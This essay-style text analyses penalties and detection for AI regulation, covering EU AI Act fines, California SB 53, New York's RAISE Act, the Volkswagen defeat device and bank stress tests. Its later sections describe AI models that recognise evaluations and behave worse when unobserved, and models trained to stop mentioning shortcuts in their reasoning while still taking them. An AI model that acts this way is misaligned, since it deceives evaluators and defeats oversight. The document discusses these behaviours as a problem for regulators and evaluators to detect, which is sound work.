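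Another of Becker's reasons applies better to companies. Judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment seems too high, so q falls as F rises. If raising the fine from €1.2 billion to €1.67 billion lowered q from 0.4 to 0.28, the expected penalty would fall from €144 million to about €140 million. This is most likely in arbitrage cases, because the firm will have given the judge a plausible reading of the rule under which it owes nothing.

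A firm also cannot pay more than it has. A company with assets of €500 million treats a fine of €1.67 billion much like one of €500 million, because the worst outcome of either is bankruptcy.

### What the AI laws charge

According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the fine for a provider of a general-purpose model can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies whether the provider breaks its duties, ignores a request for documents, answers it misleadingly, disregards an order to fix something, or denies the Commission access to a model for testing.

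*Chapter XII* of the Act sets three levels of maximum fines for AI systems. The highest is 7% of turnover or €35 million, for banned practices. The maximum is 3% or €15 million for breaches of most other duties, and 1% or €7.5 million for misleading an authority. Large companies face whichever figure is higher. Small and medium-sized firms face whichever is lower, and the 2026 amendments extended this relief to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies for everything except banned practices. A small firm with a turnover of €40 million that sells non-compliant hiring software therefore risks at most €1.2 million. Fines for general-purpose models have no equivalent relief for smaller firms.

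American penalties are much smaller. California's Senate Bill 53 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own safety framework, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). An analysis for the California Legislature shows that an earlier version of the bill would have allowed $10 million. Its vetoed predecessor, Senate Bill 1047, had tied penalties to the cost of computation, at up to 10% for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a model that used $500 million of computation, the maximum penalties would have been $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for later ones.

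The penalties in New York's RAISE Act fell in much the same way. The version the legislature passed in 2025 allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the amended law allows $1 million and $3 million.

The last column below shows the largest gain that the maximum penalty would make unprofitable for a firm with a turnover of €40 billion. The calculation uses the deterrence condition, again with d = 0.3 and q = 0.4.

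| Law and breach | Maximum penalty | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned practices | €2.8 billion | €336 million |
| EU AI Act, most other duties, including those for general-purpose models | €1.2 billion | €144 million |
| EU AI Act, misleading an authority about an AI system | €400 million | €48 million |
| New York RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | $360,000 |
| New York RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $120,000 |
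| California SB 53 | $1 million | $120,000 |

Some developers are already larger than the invented firm. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing described in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. Even for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that SB 53's strictest rules cover, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue.

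The European cap grows with the company, but with a lag, because it depends on turnover in the preceding financial year. In EU competition cases, that means the year before the decision. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. A full year at that pace would bring in $5.6 billion, which would put the cap at $168 million. At the pace of the third quarter of 2026, a full year would bring in $68 billion, and the cap would be about $2 billion. When a company is growing that fast, a regulator that decides a year later may be able to impose a fine several times larger.

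SB 53 may still deter some violations. Publishing a safety framework costs little, so a developer probably gains little by refusing, and one caught making false statements about catastrophic risk would lose more than the penalty. The cap also applies per violation, and a long-running breach could arguably count as several. But a developer that could release a model a month earlier by skipping a test it had promised to run might gain tens of millions of dollars. A $1 million penalty would not deter that at any plausible values of d and q.

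### Proportionality as a limit

The AI Act requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", but the last two requirements can conflict. A fine has to be larger to dissuade firms when breaches are hard to detect, yet a proportionate fine has to fit the gravity of the breach, which doesn't depend on the chance of detection.

In setting a fine on a model provider, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and any commitments the provider made under a code of practice. The list for AI systems is longer and includes the firm's size and market share, its cooperation, whether it acted intentionally, and any financial benefit it gained or loss it avoided. Neither list mentions the chance that the breach would have gone undetected. The closest item is how the authority learned of the breach, particularly whether the firm reported it. Considering self-reporting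 makes economic sense because a firm that reports itself has set d to one, so a much smaller F is enough to deter it, €500 million in the example.

The EU's highest court can cancel, reduce or increase any of the Commission's fines under the Act. A firm estimating F should therefore use the amount likely to remain after an appeal, which may be well below the headline figure.

American courts apply a constitutional limit to the size of penalties. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a traveller tried to leave the country without declaring $357,144 in lawfully earned cash. The Supreme Court ruled that the government could not keep all of it, because that would be grossly disproportional to failing to fill in a form. A regulator that wanted several hundred million dollars for a missing document would face the same objection, even if missing documents were hard to detect.

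### Proportionality as a design

Scaling penalties to severity also gives a firm that has already broken a rule a reason not to commit a worse violation, an effect economists call *marginal deterrence*. If the fine for a late report equals the fine for concealing a disaster, a firm that has already missed the deadline faces no larger fine for concealing the disaster. SB 53 scales its penalties by severity but caps them at $1 million, which leaves little room to separate a serious violation from a catastrophic one.

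The AI Act's scales of fines have a gap of this kind. Suppose a national authority is investigating the €40 billion firm for breaching its duties on a high-risk system, with a possible fine of €1.2 billion. Misleading answers would cut the authority's chance of proving the breach from 80% to 30%, which lowers the firm's expected fine by €600 million. The fine for the misleading answers themselves is at most €400 million, and the firm pays it only if the authority finds out. On these numbers the firm would do better to mislead. The fines for general-purpose models largely avoid the problem, because misleading the Commission carries the same maximum fine as the breach.

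Lawmakers also have to choose the base for a proportional penalty. Turnover is easy to look up and makes a fine noticeable to a large company, but it has no fixed relation to what the firm gains from a breach. A giant firm may save very little, while a laboratory with hardly any sales may gain, for example, a lead over its rivals that brings in billions from investors. SB 1047 would have handled the laboratory's case better because it linked the penalty to the cost of computation.

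A fine based on the gain fits the deterrence condition directly, since F would be G ÷ (d × q), but the gain is hard to measure. Apple's managers estimated what each response to the American injunction would cost the company, but Apple produced those papers only under court order, and a firm that expects a regulator to read its estimates may stop writing them down. A workable compromise would set the maximum fine at a share of turnover or a multiple of the gain, whichever is higher, so that a regulator with good evidence of the gain could base the fine on it.

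### Taking back the profit

Courts and regulators can also order a firm to surrender its profits, but this alone never deters a firm that weighs only expected gains and losses. If the worst outcome is handing back the gain G, the firm's expected profit is G − d × q × G, which is positive whenever the firm has any chance of keeping the gain. In the example, the firm would expect to keep €176 million of its €200 million.

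Surrender of profits is still useful alongside a fine. The condition becomes d × q × (G + F) > G, and the fine needed in the example drops by exactly G, from about €1.67 billion to €1.47 billion. Surrender is also easier to defend as proportionate, because the firm was never entitled to the profits.

With AI, the profit may be a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission settled with Everalbum, a photo app it accused of misleading users about face recognition. The settlement required the company to delete those users' photos and the models it had developed from them. A fine alone would have let the company keep the models and treat the payment as a cost of training.

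### Daily penalties and market restrictions

A fine for past conduct must be large enough to offset both d and q. A payment that grows each day a firm disobeys an order doesn't need to be, because the authority has already found the conduct and ruled on it.

Under the AI Act's new Article 75c, the AI Office can impose payments of up to 5% of a firm's average daily turnover for each day that it refuses an inspection, withholds information or fails to carry out a correction. For the €40 billion firm, that is about €5.5 million a day. If its scheme earns €200 million a year, or about €550,000 a day, the payments would be ten times the scheme's earnings. Apple announced new terms in the European dispute over its app store when it faced periodic penalties and a 60-day deadline.

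These payments cover the AI systems that the AI Office supervises, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those inside very large online platforms and search engines. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists several exceptions, including systems for law enforcement, border management and the courts. The powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The position is less clear for the models themselves, because the article on fines for model providers mentions periodic payments in its rules for setting the amount but grants only a power to fine.

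Daily payments also don't recover past gains, so a firm can run a scheme until the order arrives, then comply at once and pay nothing. The payments work best alongside a fine, or where regulators move quickly.

Keeping a product off the market can cost a firm far more than a fine. The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models, now in effect, include restricting access to the European market (Quartz, 2026). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission do so by interim order, before opening formal proceedings, on a *prima facie* finding of a breach, meaning one that looks well founded at first sight. If the €40 billion firm makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, it takes in about €22 million a day there, and 76 days off the market would cost it €1.67 billion in sales.

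An interim order partly avoids the problem of a low q because it requires only a prima facie finding, which is easier to reach than a final one. The regulation confines such orders to urgent cases with a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. That condition fits an AI agent that has escaped from a test, but not a missing summary of training content. An order would also affect every European business that relies on the model. The Commission and the provider will both know this, so the threat is less credible the more widely people use the model.

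### Making individuals pay

Managers decide whether to exploit a loophole, but a company's fine falls mostly on its shareholders. A manager who earns a bonus from the scheme, and who has probably changed jobs by the time of the judgment, may support it even when the firm's expected penalty (d × q × F) is greater than its gain (G).

The same condition applies to the manager. If the bonus is €2 million and the chance of a penalty is still 0.12, the personal penalty has to exceed about €16.7 million. Few managers have that much, which is why legislatures turn to bans from the profession and, for the worst conduct, prison. Becker preferred fines where they work, because a fine transfers money from the offender to the public with little net loss, while prison harms the offender greatly and also costs the public money. Imprisonment makes most sense once fines have reached the limit of what the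 offender can pay.

The AI Act's fines fall on the provider, deployer or other operator, which is normally a company, but individuals can still be liable under other laws. The American judge in the Apple case referred a vice-president of finance to prosecutors over testimony that the judge called a lie. Personal liability suits lying in testimony, because one identifiable person does it and knows it is wrong, but it doesn't suit an ambiguous design decision to which dozens of people contributed, several of them with legal advice. Making the head of safety personally liable for every breach would also give careful people a reason to turn down the job.

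### When a fine works as a price

The deterrence condition assumes that a penalty adds to people's existing reasons for complying. The best-known evidence against that assumption comes from day-care centres in Israel.

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and when parents came late a teacher had to stay with the child. The contract mentioned no penalty. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Then six centres, chosen at random, announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more, while the other four changed nothing. At the start of week 17 the six centres dropped the fine without explanation.

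| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Centres with the fine | Centres without |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, with the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

"A Fine Is a Price" studied day-care centres that began fining parents for collecting their children late. Late arrivals rose at all six centres with the fine, doubling overall, and stayed high after the fine ended. Detection was certain and nobody could dispute the facts, so d and q were both one. The only problem was the size of the fine, F, which was 10 shekels when a babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour and a parking fine was 75.

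But a small F explains only why the fine failed to reduce lateness, not why lateness rose. Gneezy and Rustichini attribute the rise to what parents learned from the fine. Before it, parents did not know what would happen if they were late too often, and the centre might even have expelled the child. Once the fine was introduced, they learned that the worst consequence was 10 shekels, and removing it did not bring the uncertainty back. On this account, parents tested the limits gradually, which matches the steady rise in lateness over the first few weeks. The researchers do not say that fines always backfire, and they accept that a very large one would presumably have stopped the lateness.

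Ten centres in one city is a small sample. The economist Ariel Rubinstein suggested design changes for a follow-up, including that the managers agree to let him telephone them about the study. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) covered another ten centres over 18 weeks and kept records for each family. Lateness rose again in the six centres with a fine and did not fall when the fine ended. The increase was larger among families who had often been late before the fine, so the fine seems to have worsened existing lateness more than it made punctual families late.

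Survey experiments published in 2020 failed to reproduce the effect. Online respondents expected to be late less often when a hypothetical day-care centre charged a fine, and went back to their earlier answers when the fine ended. A second version about reporting income for tax gave similar results, with little sign that a fine displaced respondents' sense of obligation. People may behave differently in real situations than in imagined ones. Still, the same pair of researchers ran both field studies, and it is hard to say how general the effect is.

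The explanation based on information seems more relevant to companies than the one based on guilt. A developer unsure how a state would react to a neglected safety framework might reasonably fear lawsuits, hearings or a new law. A published maximum of $1 million replaces some of that fear with an amount the developer can budget for. The other reactions remain possible, and a legislature can remind developers of them by stating that the penalty does not replace other remedies. The EU's 2025 fines on Apple and Meta, at about 0.14% of annual revenue, were also small enough to budget for, which is one reason the accompanying orders to change their terms mattered more.

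Repeat offending by companies is another kind of evidence that penalties can fail. Lisa Monaco, then the US deputy attorney general, said in October 2021 that between 10% and 20% of significant federal criminal settlements with companies involved a company that had settled with the Justice Department before. But a bank with 200,000 employees has far more chances to offend than a small firm, and would turn up repeatedly even if each penalty had made it more careful. A better test follows the same firms over time. *Deterring Corporate Crime* (Simpson and Koper, 1992) did this for 38 corporations that had faced serious antitrust charges between 1928 and 1981, and found only modest signs that harsher sanctions reduced reoffending. Neither piece of evidence covers the firms that deterrence is mostly about, which never offended because they feared the penalty.

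### When a penalty deters too much

Fines can also be too high. Craswell and Calfee (1986), in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, explain that when nobody knows exactly where a court will draw the line, extra caution lowers a firm's chance of crossing it. A firm facing a large penalty may therefore keep adding precautions long after they have stopped being useful to anyone else.

Suppose a law requires "reasonable" testing before a model's release. Each week of testing costs €5 million, weeks beyond the twelfth find almost nothing, and a regulator reviews every release. With invented probabilities, the developer's expected costs in millions of euros are:

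| Weeks of testing | Cost of testing | Chance that a court finds it inadequate | Total with a €50 million fine | Total with a €200 million fine | Total with a €1 billion fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40 | 40% | 60 | 120 | 440 |
| 12 | 60 | 15% | 67.5 | 90 | 210 |
| 16 | 80 | 6% | 83 | 92 | 140 |
| 20 | 100 | 1% | 100.5 | 102 | 110 |

The cheapest choice is 8 weeks with the smallest fine, 12 with the middle one and 20 with the largest. So uncertainty can produce too little care or too much, depending on the size of the fine. Multiplying the fine to make up for poor detection pushes easily detected firms, which tend to be open and honest, towards the bottom row.

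Eight unnecessary weeks of testing may be justified for a system that could help someone make a biological weapon, but they are harder to justify for the labels on a chatbot. If the firm drops a lawful product instead, its customers bear much of the loss.

Effective penalties can have side effects even when the law is clear. In *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026) modelled a market in which a small company trains its AI model on the outputs of a larger company's. Such copying raises different problems from a developer distilling its own model to stay under a compute threshold. As the small company buys more output, each purchase improves its model by less and the chance of detection rises. Whatever price the larger company charges, a large enough finite penalty stops the copying completely. Users then lose, because without a competitor the larger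 company can charge monopoly prices. Sen and colleagues' remedy for cases where nobody can reliably detect the copying is for the larger company to release a cheap distilled model of its own.

### Charging more for concealment

A legislature can limit both errors by reserving its largest penalties for firms that hide what they do. A firm with an honest but doubtful reading of the law can then disclose its arrangement and risk only a moderate penalty.

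American tax law has a penalty like this. If a court finds that a transaction had no economic substance, the taxpayer owes the missing tax plus 20% of it. If the taxpayer did not adequately disclose the transaction, the penalty is 40%.

The deterrence condition suggests that doubling the penalty for undisclosed schemes, from 20% to 40% of the tax, encourages disclosure only if detection is already very likely. Take a scheme that saves €100 million in tax, and assume that disclosing it makes detection certain. A company that discloses pays €120 million if it loses, so its expected cost is q × 120. One that conceals pays €140 million if the authority finds the scheme and the company loses, so its expected cost is d × q × 140. The q cancels out, and disclosure is cheaper only if d is above 120 ÷ 140, or about 86%. At d = 0.3, the penalty for an undisclosed scheme would have to exceed 300% of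 the tax to make disclosure cheaper.

In addition to the 40% penalty, Congress requires taxpayers and their advisers to report certain kinds of tax shelter and penalizes them separately if they don't. An adviser who reports a scheme raises the chance of detection for every client who bought it. An AI law intended to make developers disclose doubtful arrangements would need something similar, because a surcharge that courts would accept as proportionate is unlikely to be enough while the chance of detection is as low as 30%.

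## How can a regulator detect conduct designed to pass its tests?

About 590,000 diesel cars that Volkswagen sold in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, fully cleaned their exhaust only during laboratory tests. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which approves cars for sale, reports in *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* that in normal driving they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, a harmful air pollutant. Volkswagen had no respectable legal argument for this and relied entirely on keeping the chance of detection low, which it did for years.

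### How the software recognised a test

A laboratory measures emissions on a chassis dynamometer, which holds the car in place while its wheels turn. The car follows a fixed pattern of speeds. The main American pattern lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 kilometres. Regulators publish these patterns so that any laboratory can repeat a result and every manufacturer faces the same test, but manufacturers also learn exactly which pattern identifies a test.

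Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, worked out the details from the engine software and from technical documents that car enthusiasts trade online. Bosch, which supplied the engine computer, had documented the check as an "acoustic condition". It worked roughly like this:

1. When the engine started, the software presumed that a test was under way, provided that temperatures and air pressure were within wide limits. They nearly always were.
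2. It then compared the distance travelled with the time elapsed, using stored curves that matched known official tests. There were seven pairs of curves at first and later ten.
3. Once the car had strayed outside every pair, the software switched to its settings for normal driving.
4. In later versions, three of the pairs also ruled out a test if the driver turned the steering wheel more than 20 degrees for about a second. Nobody needs to steer a car on a dynamometer.

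Volkswagen's software could use a crude check for test conditions as long as it didn't miss a real test, which would have exposed the company. If it mistook ordinary driving for a test, the car just ran clean for longer. General Motors had relied on a single clue, the air conditioning, in its Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. Laboratories then tested cars with the air conditioning off, so the engine switched to a dirtier fuel mixture whenever a driver turned it on. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and recalled the cars.

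Volkswagen gained by cheating because keeping emissions low wore out the car's soot filter. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, against a required 120,000.

Contag and colleagues then searched 926 versions of the engine software for the same check and found 406 potential *defeat devices*, as the law calls such mechanisms. Their search tool worked only because they already knew what to look for. A regulator examining millions of lines of unfamiliar code before the scandal would have had a much harder job.

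### A road test that cost $69,387

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, helped expose Volkswagen's fraud while trying to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could meet the strict American emissions limits, according to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019). It hired a team at West Virginia University to measure some diesel cars' emissions on the road. The team proposed a budget of about $193,662 and got about $69,387, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

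In spring 2013, Thompson, Carder and colleagues put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them around California. They reported in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014) that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. Both had passed in the laboratory, where the first emitted 0.022 grams per kilometre, about half the limit. Its road emissions were therefore roughly 30 to 70 times its laboratory emissions.

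The third car mostly stayed within the limit, except on hilly rural roads, so it was hard to blame the instruments or the traffic for the other two cars' high emissions. Thompson and colleagues warned against generalising from three cars and didn't name the manufacturers. The university later confirmed in *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015) that the two high-emitting cars were Volkswagens.

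The team submitted its report in May 2014. Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall that December, and its engineers admitted the truth to California's regulator only in September 2015. In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

### What changed when Europe tested on the road

After Volkswagen's cheating was revealed in America, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. About 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times that limit, according to an article from the University of Michigan LSA. These manufacturers had not hidden their devices, but claimed they were exempt because the law allows a car to reduce its emissions controls for reasons such as protecting the engine. Volkswagen's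 conduct in America was plain evasion, whereas much of this was avoision, which falls in the grey area between legal avoidance and illegal evasion.

Better measurement alone would not have been enough. The European Commission's own laboratory, the Joint Research Centre, had already been finding the gap between laboratory and road emissions since 2012, and the Commission had been working on a road test since 2007.

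From September 2017 new models had to pass an emissions test on public roads, measured with portable instruments. The rules initially let a car emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, to allow for measurement error. This multiple later fell to 1.43 and, in September 2023, to 1.1. For a diesel car with a laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre, the road limit therefore fell from 168 to 88.

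The Joint Research Centre's *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023) reported results for 117 cars. Most of the diesels approved under the old system emitted far more than their limit on the road, in some cases several grams per kilometre. All of the roughly 90 cars approved under the new system met the road limits. But the centre tested them within the temperatures, altitudes and driving styles that the rules specify, so a manufacturer could still have designed a car to be clean only under those conditions. Before the test took effect, Peter Mock of the ICCT had warned that it did not fully cover normal driving.

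Roadside measurements are more reassuring. Remote sensing instruments read the exhaust of passing cars, with no obvious cue to alert the driver or the car's software. IVL's *Real-driving emissions from diesel passenger cars measured by remote sensing* pooled more than 200,000 readings and found that their averages agreed well with those from portable instruments. TU Dresden's *3 Lessons from the diesel emission scandal* (2025) used roadside data from 2013 to 2023 and found that emissions from new diesels had come close to the low levels of petrol cars. Cheating on a formal test would not easily explain that result.

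EU law changed as well as the test. The European Commission gained the power to test vehicles itself, suspend approvals and impose penalties, and national authorities must now check cars already in use, according to the European Court of Auditors. In America, a week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would start screening for defeat devices. The ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* (2019) gives governments and outside groups a seven-step method for screening vehicles by testing them, without having to read the vehicles' code.

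### Unannounced and random checks

Roadside sensing works because every trip might be a test. Other regulators can get a similar effect by choosing times, places or records at random. If a firm breaks a rule in 5% of its transactions and an inspector examines 60 of them at random, the chance of finding at least one breach is

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%.

When checks are random, a firm cannot improve its odds of passing by behaving well on a particular day. But random checks are much worse at finding rare failures than common ones. If a failure happens once in 10,000 uses, an inspector needs about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Random checks therefore work better for a car that pollutes on every trip than for an AI model that very occasionally gives dangerous advice.

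Unannounced inspections disrupt honest firms, which have to keep staff and records ready for a visit that may never come. The sample also has to look like ordinary business, because a firm that recognises the test has nearly as much warning as a letter would have given it.

### Should a test be secret?

A regulator can also announce the date of a test but keep its content secret. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, did this to some extent for years. It calculates how much each large bank would lose in an imaginary severe recession and uses the result to set part of that bank's capital requirement. It published the scenario each year without asking for comments and kept many details of its models secret.

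Keeping the model secret makes the test harder to optimise against. Suppose a bank has $10 billion in loans on which the Federal Reserve's model predicts a loss of 8%. The bank discovers that the model predicts a loss of only 4% on another kind of loan that is just as risky. By switching, it cuts its predicted loss by $400 million while its actual risk stays the same.

Banks replied that a capital requirement is a legal duty and that they should be able to see how the government calculates it. In December 2024 the Federal Reserve said it would revise the tests, and industry groups sued it the same month to get more transparency and a say in the rules. On 30 September 2026, the Federal Reserve Board (2026) finalised changes to make the tests more transparent and banks' requirements less volatile. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that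 the vote was 6 to 1 and that the public will be able to comment on scenarios and models every year.

*美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍, in Chinese) reports that the Federal Reserve will average each bank's last two stress-test results from 2028. The Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level. Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the changes, warned that they would significantly weaken both the tests and the banks' resilience. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the pressure group Better Markets, thinks the tests are an increasingly empty exercise, and that supervisors should stop using them to set capital and instead use them flexibly to find weaknesses. The banks' trade associations said that openness would make the tests more accurate.

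The associations' argument has merit, because outsiders cannot correct an error in a secret model. But averaging also reduces the effect of any surprise. If a new scenario exposes an extra loss worth one percentage point of capital, the bank's requirement rises by only half a point in the first year. Another change works against gaming, because banks with large trading businesses will face two different market shocks and the worse result will count. A portfolio arranged to look good under one shock may look bad under the other.

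A supervisor can be open about its standard without revealing the next test. It could publish 20 scenarios, take comments on all of them, and draw two at random after recording the banks' holdings. Banks would know every scenario they might face, and the cheapest way to prepare would be to become safer under all 20. This would not correct a model flaw that affects every scenario.

### Making firms and employees disclose

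An authority can require people to report schemes instead of searching for them itself. Since 2004, British law has required promoters of tax schemes with certain features to report the schemes to HMRC, usually within five working days of offering them to clients. HMRC gives each scheme a number, which clients have to put on their tax returns. HMRC therefore learns how the scheme works and who used it, and Parliament can sometimes close the loophole before many people have used it.

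Under compulsory disclosure, cautious advisers report ordinary transactions to be safe, and officials have to read them all. The list of features that triggers disclosure is itself a proxy, so a promoter can design a scheme that has none of them.

American car regulation imposes a similar duty. A manufacturer applying for approval must list every device that alters the emissions controls, state the conditions it senses and justify its use (ICCT 2016). This did not stop Volkswagen, because a company prepared to cheat on the test will also leave the device off the list. But a regulator can prove that the omission is a breach without arguing about whether the device was justified. European law had effectively the same exemptions, but different procedures for obtaining them and different penalties for not disclosing, which helps explain why European manufacturers could still argue about exemptions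 after the road tests.

Employees often know about conduct that regulators don't. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when the penalties exceed $1 million. Such rewards work best for concealed breaches with large fines. They work less well for arbitrage, because an employee who reports an arguably lawful scheme gets nothing if the court accepts it. They would also do little under California's Senate Bill 53, where a 30% share of the maximum penalty would be $300,000, probably much less than a senior researcher would risk by falling out with an AI company. The law protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but it does not pay them.

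Internal documents are the best evidence of purpose, as Apple's and Lehman's were. But regulators get them late, usually after someone has already become suspicious. Regulators also have to use them carefully, because if every frank memo about risk becomes evidence, managers will discuss risk by telephone instead of in writing.

Many laws respond to these problems by having firms police themselves. American courts reduce penalties for companies with "effective" compliance programmes, which include codes of conduct, training and internal controls meant to prevent breaches. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), Krawiec argued that there was little evidence that these programmes reduce misconduct and growing evidence that many are just for show. A firm can easily copy the visible parts, and a court has trouble telling afterwards whether they worked. This weakens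 deterrence for bad firms and leads good ones to buy programmes they may not need in case something goes wrong. Krawiec accepts that most managers sincerely want to prevent breaches.

AI laws that rely on published safety frameworks are prone to the same problem. An official can check in an afternoon that a framework exists and has a chapter on biological weapons, but needs access to people and records to find out whether the company has ever delayed a release because of the framework.

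### When two failures make a pass

Even a regulator with honest test results can run into trouble because of how it wrote the requirement. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, proved a result about regulators who cannot look inside an AI system and see only how it performs on a test. They asked when a regulator can set up incentives that keep every non-compliant provider out of the market and every compliant one in. The answer is that it can do so only if every random mixture of failing behaviours also fails. (There is also a technical condition about borderline cases. With it, the result works in both directions: if both conditions hold, suitable incentives exist.)

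Suppose the law requires a diagnostic tool to be right more than 70% of the time for each of two groups of patients. A company has two models, neither of which complies, so it tosses a coin for each patient to decide which one to use.

| Tool | Accuracy, group 1 | Accuracy, group 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | Fails |
| Model B | 60% | 90% | Fails |
| Coin toss between them | 75% | 75% | Passes |

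The company has improved neither model. No incentive scheme can handle this. Suppose that entering the market costs €100,000 and that what a provider may earn depends on its test results. To keep models A and B out, the regulator must hold the expected earnings from each to €100,000 or less. The expected earnings from the coin toss are the average of the two, so they cannot exceed €100,000 either. But the coin toss complies, so the regulator is supposed to make entering the market with it worthwhile.

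A regulator could refuse all such mixtures, but this would also shut out honest providers, because a single model that is right 75% of the time for both groups produces the same evidence as the coin toss. A model could score 100% for one group and 70% for the other and still fail, and a second model could fail with the reverse scores. A coin toss between the two would average 85% for each group, so a rule that blocks every mixture of failing models has to require an average above 85% across the two groups. That rule would reject a decent model that scores 80% for both.

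The other solution is to change the requirement. Singh and colleagues suggest a weighted average of the groups' accuracy, which a firm cannot exploit by mixing. But a model that is 95% accurate for one group and 55% accurate for the other averages 75% with equal weights, so the regulator would lose much of the protection it wanted for the worse-served group.

Whether the coin toss counts as arbitrage depends on the law's purpose. If the purpose is for each group to get the right diagnosis at least 70% of the time, the mixture achieves it. The mixture looks more like arbitrage if the law was meant to make companies build a model that works for everyone. The theorem cannot settle which purpose is right, but it matters to regulators because a very common kind of rule can have the same structure. Any checklist that a provider fails by missing a single item may be affected, even if each item would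 be enforceable by itself. Mixing is also practical, since companies that offer AI services can already send different requests to different models.

Singh and colleagues simulated a provider whose results mixed three prohibited patterns equally. The provider got a licence when the regulator tested against each pattern separately, but not when it tested against all mixtures of the patterns.

The theorem assumes that a system behaves the same in use as in the test, and that providers respond rationally to expected earnings. Volkswagen's cars violated the first assumption, and rewording the emissions limit would not have helped.

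### Tests that an AI model can recognise

Developers and governments judge AI models largely by *evaluations*, tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. Researchers have repeatedly found that advanced models can distinguish many evaluations from ordinary use much better than chance. Developers have also published examples of models' written reasoning that describe a situation as looking like a test. Evaluations are often recognizable because they involve an invented company, a conveniently placed opportunity to misbehave and a scenario tidier than real work.

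A model that recognises a test may still behave the same way during the test as in ordinary use. But in some experiments, models behaved worse after researchers suppressed the internal signs that they had recognised a test. A good score is therefore weaker evidence than it looks if the model can tell it is being evaluated. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately configured software to detect emissions tests. A model, however, can learn to distinguish tests from ordinary use during training without anyone at the company intending it, so an investigator may find no incriminating emails.

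Volkswagen's software ran the car clean whenever it could not rule out a test. An AI model that did the same would have to behave well nearly all the time if evaluators made their tests indistinguishable from ordinary work, for example by building them from real tasks. Evaluators can also change details that should not matter, such as names and formatting, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. They could review a random sample of real conversations, which is the nearest equivalent of a roadside sensor, but this raises obvious privacy problems.

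Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators can read it for signs of cheating. But if a developer penalises a model for taking shortcuts, and the penalty also applies to what the model writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to stop mentioning shortcuts rather than stop taking them. An evaluator who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would conclude that the training had worked, even if the model took as many as before.

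A regulator would make the same mistake if it fined developers for every worrying sentence in a model's reasoning. Developers would then have a reason to train such sentences away, and the regulator would lose one of its few ways to see the problem. It would do better to require developers to keep records of the reasoning, disclose any training that put pressure on it, and check it against what the model did.

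### What AI regulators may inspect

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models. It can also evaluate a model if the documents are insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can do this through a programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code, and can appoint independent experts to help.

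When a regulator tests an AI system through an interface that the provider set up for it, the provider knows which requests come from the regulator. Laboratory dynamometer tests of cars have the same weakness. Testers can reduce this risk by also using an ordinary customer's account and comparing the answers. EU product law already lets national authorities inspect without warning, acquire samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them, and the AI Act extends these powers to AI systems. For high-risk systems, authorities can also see training data, but they can see the source code only if other ways of checking compliance have proved insufficient.

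American states require much less. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to report serious incidents and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. It gives no agency the power to test a model. New York's amended RAISE Act sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which has long supervised banks but has little experience of testing AI.

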